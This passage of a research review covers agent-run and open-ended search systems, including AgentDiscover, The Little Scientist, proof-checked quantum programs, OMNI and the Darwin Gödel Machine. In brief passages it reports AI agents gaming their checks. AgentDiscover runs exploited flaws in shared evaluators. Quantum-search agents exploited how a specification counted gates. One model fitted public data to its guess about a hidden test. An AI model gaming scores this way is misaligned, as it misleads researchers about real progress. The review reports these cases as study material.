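### How AgentDiscover searches

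AgentDiscover divides a run into sessions, each with a new agent that remembers nothing of the earlier ones. A session goes as follows:

1. The agent reads the task, the best score so far and a target to beat.
2. It queries a database of all earlier ideas, candidates and lessons.
3. It names the idea it will use, edits the program and tries it out, often with tools it has written itself.
4. It predicts the score and submits the candidate. A server runs the evaluator and returns the score, the distance to the target and the number of candidates left.
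5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it stalls, reaches the limit or finds that a new session would be cheaper.
6. It writes a lesson for later sessions, including experiments that never became candidates.

The next agent inherits the database, the tools and any notes. Between sessions, an optional meta agent reads the transcripts and writes advice on how to search, without seeing the candidates' code.

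The database records which idea each candidate uses and which candidates it came from, so one query can reproduce an older selection rule. Suppose a circle-packing run has tried a grid layout 14 times with a best score of 2.61, simulated annealing six times with 2.63, and a spiral once with 2.58. A query for the best candidate of each idea returns a MAP-Elites archive with three cells. The agent can also sort the ideas by best score, which puts annealing first, or by fewest attempts, which puts the spiral first. It can decide how to weigh the two lists, whereas ShinkaEvolve and TTT-Discover use a formula.

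Farahbakhsh and colleagues collected more than 2,500 queries that agents wrote. On a task about spacing out 14 points, all the best candidates had the same parent, and the agent went back to that parent instead of modifying the current best candidate. In another run, an agent searched old lessons for algorithms that had been recommended in several sessions but never tried. On a separate problem, agents in earlier sessions had submitted candidates they knew would score below the record, which a hill climber would have discarded. A later agent listed these candidates with the hypothesis each one tested.

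An agent that can run code could tamper with its own score. The evaluator's code therefore never enters the agent's workspace, and the agent can read the database freely but can add to it only through a few fixed commands. These restrictions did not stop every exploit, since these runs exposed some of the flaws in shared evaluators.

### Twenty-four problems

Farahbakhsh and colleagues tested AgentDiscover on 24 problems in mathematics, computer systems, programming contests, chip programming and biology. On 11 of them, every system used the same model and could submit at most 100 candidates. AgentDiscover had the best score on seven of these and tied for best on the other four.

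Comparing systems by the number of candidates favours an agent, however, because OpenEvolve uses up a candidate on every edit, while AgentDiscover can try ten variations in its own workspace and submit one. A more informative comparison, at equal cost, used a hiring test from Anthropic in which a program must finish a calculation on a simulated processor in as few cycles as possible. The table gives the lowest cycle count for each amount spent on model calls.

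| System | $25 | $50 | $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDiscover | 1,016 | 976 | 960 |
| EvoX | 1,225 | 1,153 | 1,098 |
| CORAL | 1,257 | 1,214 | 1,148 |
| OpenEvolve | 1,248 | 1,213 | 1,174 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 1,344 | 1,218 | 1,187 |

AgentDiscover did better with $25 than any other system did with $100. In a second run it finished at 1,010 cycles, still better than EvoX's best.

The team also entered four systems in five past contests from AtCoder, a Japanese programming site. Within each contest, it spent the same amount on every system, between $120 and $200. These are the places the systems' programs would have taken among the original competitors.

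| Contest | OpenEvolve | EvoX | CORAL | AgentDiscover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHC006 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| AHC012 | 5 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| AHC015 | 15 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| AHC025 | 37 | 21 | 2 | 1 |
| AHC041 | 10 | 31 | 1 | 1 |

AgentDiscover would also have won two more contests, from TTT-Discover's set of tasks. Solutions to past contests are often public, so the model may have seen some in training. But all four systems used the same model, so their ranking against each other is more trustworthy than their places among human contestants. If people's later submissions count too, AgentDiscover comes first in two of the five contests in the table and between third and fifth in the others.

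On the low-peak convolution problem, AgentDiscover reached 1.50274, which ranked first on the EinsteinArena leaderboard at the time. This result is weaker evidence about the search because the agents had web access for both convolution problems and could look up published constructions.

Most of these scores each come from a single run. The team repeated nine tasks two or three times, and AgentDiscover had the best average on all nine. On five of them, its worst run beat every other system's best run, although the other systems' scores on one of those five were single published figures.

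AgentDiscover's lead is probably real, but its cause is less clear. Unlike OpenEvolve, it lets the agent choose what to build on and experiment before submitting. Farahbakhsh and colleagues credit both differences, but they did not separate their effects by testing an agent that has the same tools but uses a fixed rule to choose what to build on. They also did not test agents that start every session with an empty database, which would show how much the stored discoveries contribute.

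### CORAL and the value of a fresh start

CORAL, an earlier 2026 system by Ao Qu, Han Zheng and colleagues, also lets coding agents run the search. Its agents share their attempts, notes and skills as ordinary files. CORAL matched or beat OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and EvoX on all 11 tasks with a limit of 100 candidates, so AgentDiscover is not the only system to show an advantage for agent-run search. But EvoX beat CORAL at every level of spending in the hiring test, so letting an agent run the search evidently does not guarantee better results.

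Farahbakhsh and colleagues attribute their lead over CORAL to how AgentDiscover handles context, the text that a model rereads at every call. If each call adds 5,000 tokens, a session of 100 calls reads about 25 million tokens, while four sessions of 25 calls read 6.5 million, not counting what each new agent reads to catch up. A long context may also keep an agent following its earlier reasoning. Across the experiments, starting a new session after more than five candidates without progress raised both the chance and the size of an improvement. However, the agents chose when to stop, so the sessions that ended may have differed from those that continued.

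To test the database, the team replayed eight sessions with the same history stored in files, arranged as in CORAL. Before submitting its first candidate, an agent with files made 1.4 times as many model calls and read 1.3 times as many tokens as one with the database. An agent with a database therefore needs fewer calls and tokens to catch up on the history, but the test ended before the team could tell whether its results were also better.

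The team tested the meta agent more fairly, copying five runs at three points each and giving one round of advice to each copy but not to the original. The next agent beat the previous best within two candidates in 73 percent of the copies and 33 percent of the originals. Two iterations later, the copy was ahead in ten of the 15 pairs, level in two and behind in three. But the advice came from Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model than the Claude Haiku 4.5 that was searching, which may explain part of the benefit.

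### The Little Scientist

In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) required an agent to state a hypothesis and predict the score before each change, then explain any difference between the prediction and the result. When progress stopped, a second agent, named after the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, suggested a new way of looking at the problem.

The task was to find the short DNA patterns that particular proteins bind to. The resulting algorithm, DALE, had an average score of 0.842 for separating real binding sites from shuffled DNA across 132 datasets, compared with 0.803 for the standard tool STREME, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. DALE also ran 11 times as fast as STREME.

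Smith describes The Little Scientist as more efficient than FunSearch because it took about 2,100 model invocations, while FunSearch needed two million programs for one admissible set. These counts aren't comparable, because an invocation here is a whole agent session averaging 106,000 tokens, whereas a FunSearch sample is one short function. Money spent is a better measure. The Little Scientist cost a few hundred dollars and the FunSearch experiment cost $800 to $1,400, a difference of a few times rather than a thousand. Even this difference is weak evidence about the method, since the problems were unrelated and Romera-Paredes and colleagues deliberately used a fast, weaker model from 2023, while Smith's model is years newer.

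Smith's own follow-up undermines the claim more seriously. Smith preregistered a plan, then removed parts of the routine one at a time and ran each version ten times. Each run allowed 15 scored attempts, so as a baseline Smith collected about 200 independent attempts by fresh agents and calculated the expected best of 15.

| Method | Score after 15 attempts | Tokens, millions | Best score on held-out data |
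|---|---|---|---|
| Full scientific routine | 0.794 | 111 | 0.877 |
| Fresh agent each time, best of 15 | 0.846 | 15 | 0.876 |
| Minimal prompt with the last attempt | 0.890 | 4 to 11 | 0.874 |

The full routine did worse than independent sampling and used about seven times as many tokens. Results fell within the agent's predicted range only 32 to 61 percent of the time. The predictions were mostly too optimistic and did not become more accurate during a run, and removing them did not worsen performance.

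The minimal prompt contained the problem, the starting program, instructions for the evaluator and the agent's previous attempt. Building on an earlier program helped on the 15 datasets that guided the search, where this prompt clearly beat independent sampling, but the advantage disappeared on 53 held-out datasets. In one run of a version without the routine, the held-out score rose from 0.816 to 0.844, then fell to 0.699 as the agent kept making changes that raised the search score but no longer improved the algorithm.

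Smith concludes that such agents only sample and recombine what training put into their weights, but one model and one task are too little evidence for that claim. The result does count against making an agent write out its reasoning at every step, and it shows that a convincing research routine can add cost without improving results. It doesn't contradict AgentDiscover's results, where a fresh agent decides when to look up old lessons.

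### Proof as the evaluator

In *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues (2026) used teams of Gemini 4 agents at Google DeepMind to design algorithms for future quantum computers. For most of these problems, an evaluator cannot run each candidate, because ordinary computers can simulate only small or restricted quantum programs and today's quantum computers are too small and error-prone for large ones.

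The team used proofs instead. For each problem, researchers wrote a specification in Lean that defined what the program must do and how to measure its resource use. They left gaps for the program, its resource use and the proofs, which the agents filled in. A separate verifier confirmed that every proof was valid and that no agent had altered the specification. For most tasks, the measure was the number of qubits, the units of quantum memory, multiplied by the number of T gates, a type of operation that is resource-intensive on error-corrected machines.

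| Task | Best earlier cost | New cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing the arcsine function | over 1.08 × 10⁸ | 3.70 × 10⁵ | over 290 times |
| Slowing of alpha particles in fusion fuel | 5.42 × 10¹⁵ | 4.59 × 10¹⁴ | 11.8 times |
| Light-driven chemistry of a 47-atom molecule | 4.98 × 10¹⁵ | 6.06 × 10¹⁴ | 8.2 times |
| Energy levels of a drug-processing enzyme | 1.09 × 10¹² | 4.37 × 10¹¹ | 2.5 times |

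On a fifth task, searching a list with several queries at once, the new algorithms needed up to 2.57 times fewer rounds.

The largest reduction, for arcsine, depended least on formal proof. A search limited to versions that an ordinary computer can test in seconds reduced the resources required by a factor of about 260. Proof then let the agents use a wider set of operations, which saved another 11 percent. Anthropic's *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude* (2026) also reports large gains, and does not state that formal proof was the check. Claude worked largely on its own with an automated evaluator and improved on the best published designs, in some cases by a factor of ten or more.

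Proof was essential for the fusion problem. The main idea was to describe the electrons by position instead of momentum when calculating the forces between them. No more than two electrons can occupy the same point, so the program can ignore many impossible arrangements. It needs 12.8 times fewer steps, but each step uses 1.42 times as many T gates, so the total number of T gates is about nine times lower. The rest of the reduction comes from using 4,338 qubits instead of 5,650.

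A proof shows only that a result meets its specification. Some agents found loopholes that researchers had to close. One involved exploiting how the specification counted one kind of gate, without improving the circuit. The specification also limits what agents can find. The one for light-driven chemistry requires correct behaviour even on physically impossible states, to match the earlier method.

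### Evolutionary search or an alternative?

Shirobokov and colleagues prescribed no search loop. Each researcher chose how to organise a team, from a single agent to a hierarchy, and no algorithm picked parent programs. In that sense the work is an alternative to evolutionary search, but it keeps the features that matter most for accumulating improvements. A shared wiki stored the best verified program for each problem, new teams could start from that program, and an outside check determined what counted as an improvement.

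The teams also exchanged information that an archive of scored programs can't hold. The wiki contained partial proofs and notes on dead ends, one of which stopped two other teams from pursuing a shortcut that could not work. Agents also criticised one another's untested ideas at scheduled conferences. In the light-driven chemistry search, the largest single saving, 34 percent, began as one team's conference proposal, which a second team refined and proved. The record in that search passed from one team to another eight times, and the final program combines techniques from three teams.

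Once both channels were open, ideas from within a team accounted for an average of 61 percent of the cost reduction across the three scientific problems, conferences for 24 percent and the wiki for 15 percent. The share from other teams ranged from 13 percent on the fusion problem to 63 percent on the enzyme problem. The researchers report no runs without sharing, so these figures don't show what isolated teams would have achieved. One drop in cost during the fusion search came from a change that left no trace in the final program.

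### What an agent-run search gives up

A fixed search is easy to run in parallel because each proposal is a short, separate call. Within an agent's session, each step depends on the last, so adding machines does not speed up the session. Several agents can still share one memory. In AgentDiscover's tests on database scheduling, four agents found good solutions sooner than one, but there was no clear difference between four agents and one when spending was equal.

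Comparison also becomes harder when an agent makes up its strategy as it goes, because changing the model changes both the proposals and the search. OpenEvolve's strategy, by contrast, is a set of written rules that another team can run again with a different model, as Gupta and colleagues did. The ancestry of a result is less certain too. A fixed algorithm can record which parent it put in the prompt, whereas AgentDiscover's agents declare their candidates' parents themselves. The system separately logs what each agent looked up, which helps, but an agent may look at a program without building on it.

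The main argument for agent-run search is that it gains more from a stronger model than fixed search does, but this also remains untested. Farahbakhsh and colleagues used several models, but mostly on different tasks. A direct test would run an agent and a fixed search on the same problems, each with a weak model and a strong one, and measure whether the agent's lead grows with the stronger model.

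## Search without a fixed objective and the claim that it scales, 2023 to 2026

In almost all the language-model searches described so far, people chose the problem and designed the score. Open-ended search has no single fixed goal. Kenneth Stanley leads an open-endedness team at Lila Sciences, a company that runs automated laboratories. He defines open-ended search as a divergent search that "continues to produce interesting discoveries indefinitely". Ideally, he adds in the company's *What's a Science Startup Doing with an Open-Endedness Team?* (2026), the discoveries become more interesting the longer the search runs.

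The most ambitious claim about accumulation is that a system should keep making discoveries for as long as it has computing power, provided it stores varied results, checks them, and chooses new problems as well as new solutions.

### Why discovery might keep growing

Each stored result can be combined with any other, so the number of possible pairs grows faster than the archive. An archive of 100 results contains 4,950 pairs, and one of 1,000 contains 499,500. If one pair in 1,000 leads to something new, the smaller archive yields about five discoveries and the larger one about 500. Adding those discoveries to the archive then creates more pairs.

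Working on a single problem also limits a search. Once a search for the best layout of 26 circles reaches that layout, it has nothing left to find. If it can pose its own problems, it can always continue, and a technique from one problem may solve another.

The weak point is the number of tries needed to find a useful pair. A random search needs about 1,000 tries per discovery with either archive, because the share of useful pairs is the same in both. The larger archive keeps the search from running out of discoveries but doesn't speed it up. If the easy combinations run out and the useful share falls, the search slows down. To speed up, it needs a way to select promising combinations before trying them.

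Roberta Raileanu, who leads the open-endedness team at Google DeepMind, argued for such systems in a London talk in June 2026, summarised in Air Street Press' *Beyond hill climbing* (2026). The proposal has three parts. Where progress is measurable, reinforcement learning can reward any solution that works, including one no person would have tried. To find new problems, Raileanu recommends a divergent search that selects for novelty and interest as well as performance. The last part is learning to discover, which means training a system on so many research tasks that it gets better at research in general. Raileanu's team built DiscoBench, which can generate more than 400 million AI research tasks. In early results, training on more tasks, and more varied ones, improved performance on unseen tasks.

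Raileanu also said that a suitable reward signal is missing: "The key is, do you have the right signal?" Search works well once there is something to reward, but nobody knows how to reward novelty or a promising dead end. As a stopgap, Raileanu suggested asking a language model what a person would find interesting.

Jeff Clune, who developed MAP-Elites with Jean-Baptiste Mouret, is more confident. In the Lila Sciences profile, Clune calls open-ended algorithms "some of the, if not the, most powerful algorithms we know of" for making breakthroughs on very hard problems. Clune and Stanley both have a commercial interest in the claim being true. Stanley's employer published the profile, and Clune cofounded Recursive Superintelligence, a company that applies open-ended search to self-improving AI.

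### OMNI and the choice of tasks

Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, including Clune and Stanley, tested Raileanu's stopgap in *OMNI* (2023), three years before the talk. A simulated agent learned skills by reinforcement learning, and a language model helped decide what it should practise.

A common method is to practise the tasks on which the agent's success rate is changing. This skips tasks that the agent has already mastered and those that are still too hard, but it can waste time on endless variations. An agent that has learned to arrange cutlery in one way can always learn another arrangement. OMNI therefore adds a filter:

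1. It compares the agent's recent success rate on each task with a longer-term average. The difference, adjusted to favour hard tasks, becomes the task's weight.
2. It shows a language model which tasks the agent does well and asks which others a person would find interesting to learn next.
3. It multiplies the weight of every boring task by 0.001.
4. It picks practice tasks at random, in proportion to their weights.

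In Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, the researchers mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring ones, such as collecting wood several times, and 1,023 that the agent could not do. BabyAI, a grid world, had 1,364 tasks made up of written instructions. In a simulated kitchen, the language model also invented the tasks and wrote code to check whether the agent had completed them. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs.

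| Environment | Random practice | Changing success rate only | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, all tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, interesting tasks | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 2 | 13 |

In Crafter and BabyAI, using the language model's judgement worked almost as well as using the right answers supplied by the researchers. But the researchers had decided in advance that repetition was boring, so the experiment shows that a language model can recognise a repeated task, which is much easier than recognising an unfamiliar task that will matter later. In the kitchen experiment, OMNI may have done better than the other two methods mainly because it proposed tasks that the agent could learn. The other methods drew their tasks at random, and most of those were too hard.

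A successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), has a language model write the code for a new simulated world along with each task. The system then compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive and keeps it only if the model still judges it interesting. According to Science News' *Can we train AI to be creative?* (2024), the system invented more than 200 tasks, including clearing dishes from the tables of a crowded restaurant. The team stopped the experiment because of the computing cost, so nobody knows whether the variety would have kept growing.

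### Choosing where to resume a search

*Intelligent Go-Explore* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2024) used a language model to judge which situations were interesting enough to explore from. The original Go-Explore, an algorithm for games that require long exploration, saves the situations it reaches, returns to a promising one and explores from there. People had to write the rules for which situations to save and revisit. Lu and colleagues used GPT-4 to make both choices and to pick the moves.

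One test was the Game of 24, in which a player must combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, a player can make (10 − 4) × (13 − 9) = 24. The archive stores partly finished calculations such as "6, 9, 13", the numbers left after computing 10 − 4. Intelligent Go-Explore solved all 100 problems within 150 operations each. On average it was 70.8 percent faster than depth-first search, which follows one line of calculation to its end before trying another. Science News reports that it also won 22 of 25 games of Coin Collector, a text game set in a maze, while the other methods won none.

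The researchers then replaced each of GPT-4's choices with a simple rule. The table shows the percentage of runs that succeeded. There were 100 runs for the Game of 24 and 25 for each of the others.

| Version | Game of 24 | BabyAI | Cooking game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 100 | 84 | 92 |
| Random moves | 68 | 24 | 0 |
| Random choice of saved situation | 96 | 48 | 76 |
| Every situation saved | 93 | 64 | 64 |
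| All three simple rules | 61 | 4 | 0 |

GPT-4's choice of moves mattered most. Its choice of where to resume mattered little in the Game of 24, which takes only three moves, but mattered more in the longer games. Saving everything did worse than saving selectively, and in BabyAI it made the archive about eight times as large. This fits the waiting-time calculation, in which the search wastes most of its tries when the archive is full of useless candidates. With only 25 runs, however, the smaller differences in the two longer games could be due to chance.

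All these games have a fixed goal, and everyday knowledge helps a model reach it. For example, a model trained on many recipes is likely to choose sensible actions when given a potato and an oven. There may be no such knowledge for a research problem.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for almost any useful change. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system keeps an archive of coding agents, each consisting of a fixed language model and the code that tells it which tools to use and how to work. It improves the agents as follows:

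1. It picks an agent from the archive.
2. A language model reads the agent's failures on a coding benchmark and suggests a new feature.
3. The agent adds the feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts between 10 and 200 benchmark tasks, with the strongest agents attempting the most.
5. It enters the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

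The chance of picking an agent as the next parent is proportional to s/(1 + n), where n is the number of its working children, s is 1/(1 + exp(−10(a − 0.5))), and a is the share of its tasks that it solves. An agent that solves 30 percent of its tasks and has no children is therefore slightly more likely to be picked (weight 0.12) than one that solves half and has four working children (weight 0.10). ShinkaEvolve uses a rule of the same form.

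After the system had produced 80 new agents, the score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, had risen from 20 to 50 percent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14 to 38 percent. These scores are now dated because the underlying models are from late 2024 and early 2025. The comparison between versions of the system will stay useful for longer.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
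|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always changes the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always changes the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version without an archive did worst, but it is a weak baseline because it continues from its latest agent even after a harmful change. The version that always changes the best agent is a fairer comparison, and the full system, which keeps an archive, beat it by 8 to 10 points. On Polyglot, the full system averaged 40.7 percent over three runs, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its advantage on that benchmark is probably real. Zhang and colleagues report only single runs for the other versions and for SWE-bench.

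The best SWE-bench agent also had two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents. A search that always modified the highest-scoring agent would not have built on either. Gupta and colleagues, however, found that no strategy reliably beat greedy search across a range of models and problems. Noisy scores may partly explain the difference, because a greedy search can keep returning to an agent that scored well by luck, whereas an archive spreads its attempts over several agents.

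Self-modification helped about as much as the archive did. When the original agent made every change, the search improved early and then levelled off. With self-modification, 51.3 percent of the new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5 percent without it. This is the most direct evidence that earlier discoveries made later ones easier, since the agents became better at modifying agents.

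Some of the gain was specific to the test. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the best agent scored 30.7 percent instead of 38, while the original agent's score hardly changed. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent evolved on SWE-bench worked even better, raising the score from 19.0 to 59.5 percent, but the agent evolved on Polyglot raised the score only from 35.6 to 36.8 percent.

The Darwin Gödel Machine supports the parts of the claim about storing varied results and checking them. It doesn't test the part about choosing new problems, because people chose the benchmarks, which stayed the same throughout. The rules for picking parents were fixed too, although *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a later system, Hyperagents, that can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the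 system would have kept improving in a longer run.

### Judging a result before its value is known

Researchers have to choose what an archive keeps before they know what will be useful. Thomas Sheppard, a member of Stanley's team, told Lila Sciences about an internship at a company that made synthetic diamonds. The company was supposed to throw out batches that looked poor, but Sheppard kept analysing one, and the discarded samples turned out to be the ones the company needed. As with the examples in Stanley and Lehman's book, nobody counted the odd batches that led nowhere.

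One solution is to judge a candidate by its descendants. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how well an agent's clade (the agent and all its descendants) performs. Unlike TTT-Discover's formula, this gives an agent credit for good grandchildren. But a new agent has no descendants to measure, so the search has to rely on a guess when it first allocates tries to that agent.

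A language model can supply the guess, but its sense of what is interesting comes from past human writing. Jakob Foerster, a computer scientist at Oxford, told Science News that OMNI-EPIC and Intelligent Go-Explore are not truly open-ended for this reason, and because their language models no longer change. Clune answered that a system with a growing library of stepping stones might eventually depart from its human origins. The archive could contain things that no person has written about, but if the same unchanging model decides what enters it, the model may reject exactly those things.

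Language models can go beyond what they have read, but their training data affects how far. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reports tests in materials science and genomics in which models had to predict results published after their training data ended. How well they did depended strongly on the share of facts that appeared only once in that data.

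Predicting a result is still different from judging an idea's worth. *Large Discovery Models* (2026) cites two studies by Si and colleagues in which language models' research ideas at first ranked above people's for novelty, but the order reversed once researchers had carried the ideas out. If judges can't rank ideas reliably before a test, a search that relies on their judgements will keep many of the wrong stepping stones.

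In their paper on OMNI, Zhang and colleagues expect that optimising against any model of what people find interesting will expose its flaws, and they suggest correcting the model with regular human feedback. In that case, the search can grow only as fast as people can check the model's judgements.

### Plateaus and conceptual leaps

In the abstract for another 2026 talk, *Superhuman Scientific Discovery*, Raileanu describes current systems as excellent at hill climbing and at combining existing ideas, but poor at posing their own problems or making conceptual leaps. In London, Raileanu also said that AI agents improve quickly and then stall, while human experts given the same problem keep improving. Sheppard similarly calls AlphaEvolve's creativity incremental and expects that "another breakthrough" will be necessary.

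AI results in mathematics from 2026 count against part of this argument, the claim that AI can't make leaps. The disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture and the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, for example, are hard to dismiss as hill climbing. But the results are little evidence of whether AI can find good questions, because people had posed the problems, often decades earlier, and a proof or a calculation could settle each one. They also give little support to open-ended search, since reasoning models produced many of them without an archive of varied candidates.

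*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured something closer to everyday research. It defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, and it tested the last two. In each of eight AI research tasks, the model described experiments in words and the same separate coding agent always carried them out, so programming skill didn't affect the comparison. Each attempt had 40 hours on one graphics processor. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two per task, and the best human attempt on each task became the baseline.

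The main measure is how much computing a model needs to match a given score. If the expert took 40 hours and the model 20, the model's multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The speed at which models reach a good result has therefore improved much faster than the quality of their final results, which fits Raileanu's description of quick early gains. However, newer models plateau later. After 30 of the 40 hours, 43 percent of Claude Fable 5.1's runs were still improving, compared with 21 percent for the older GPT-5.

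Jaffe and Sherburn also had a language model search the literature and classify 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. Some only tuned a known method, others combined several known methods, and a few changed the structure of one. None contained a newly invented component, and neither did about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. The human experts didn't invent anything either, which weakens the support this result gives Raileanu. Of their submissions, 20 percent tuned a known method, 72 percent combined several and 8 percent changed the structure of one. Forty hours on a well-defined task is probably too little time to expect inventions from anyone.

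When the researchers hid the scoring rule in four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. In almost every run, the models built their own tests instead, and Opus 5.0 often used public data that matched its guess about the hidden test.

TasteVal leaves out the choice of problem, which matters most for open-ended search. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) comes closer to covering it. It placed 12 models in simulated worlds with altered laws of physics and let them decide what to investigate. A discovery counted only if the model described the altered law correctly and had experiments to support it. GPT-6 Astra had a discovery rate of 16.7 percent, and the other 11 models had zero. However, the researchers knew these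 worlds contained something to discover, while a system that chooses its own question outside a simulation can't be sure of that.

### Measuring whether stepping stones scale

To test whether accumulation scales, it would be more useful to plot how the number of verified discoveries per unit of cost changes as the archive grows than to track the best score or the number of tasks. A rising best score isn't enough to show scaling, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's score can't pass 100 percent however many useful agents its archive contains. OMNI-EPIC's task count would keep rising even if every new task were a small variation on an old one.

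One way to measure this is to stop a long search at several points and copy its archive each time. New searches would then start with archives of, say, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 results and work on new problems with the same language model and the same budget. If they made 2, 4 and 6 discoveries, each tenfold increase in the archive would add only two, and further growth would soon become impractical. If they made 2, 20 and 200, the claim would have strong support. A search that started with an empty archive would show how much the model can do alone.

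The language model must stay the same throughout, because a newer one could raise the curve even if the archive had no effect. The budget should include the tokens used to read archived results, since a larger archive can make each prompt longer.

Counting discoveries is harder because different code may express the same idea, as *CURIO* (2026) warns, so a count of distinct programs can overstate variety. Surprise can also be a misleading measure. AutoDiscovery, which searches for hypotheses, rewards results that change a language model's beliefs. In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal, Adamson and McCallum (2026) let the model consult earlier discoveries before forming those beliefs and found that 37.5 percent of the surprises were spurious. Without a record of its discoveries, a system can keep counting repeated findings as surprising indefinitely.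 When Agarwal and colleagues measured surprise against this growing record and changed the search to avoid repetition, total surprise rose by about 31 percent on average across five fields.

Researchers could test whether a particular result was a stepping stone by removing it from the archive and repeating the later search, much as Lenski and colleagues reversed single mutations in their digital organisms. A language-model search turns out differently each time, so they would need many runs with and without that result. The Darwin Gödel Machine would be too slow for this, at two weeks per run, but a small model working on problems that are quick to check might be fast enough.

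*ThetaEvolve*'s comparison of a large archive with a small one is among the closest experiments so far to such a curve. But both searches optimized a fixed score, so the comparison could not show whether a larger archive helps a system find new problems.
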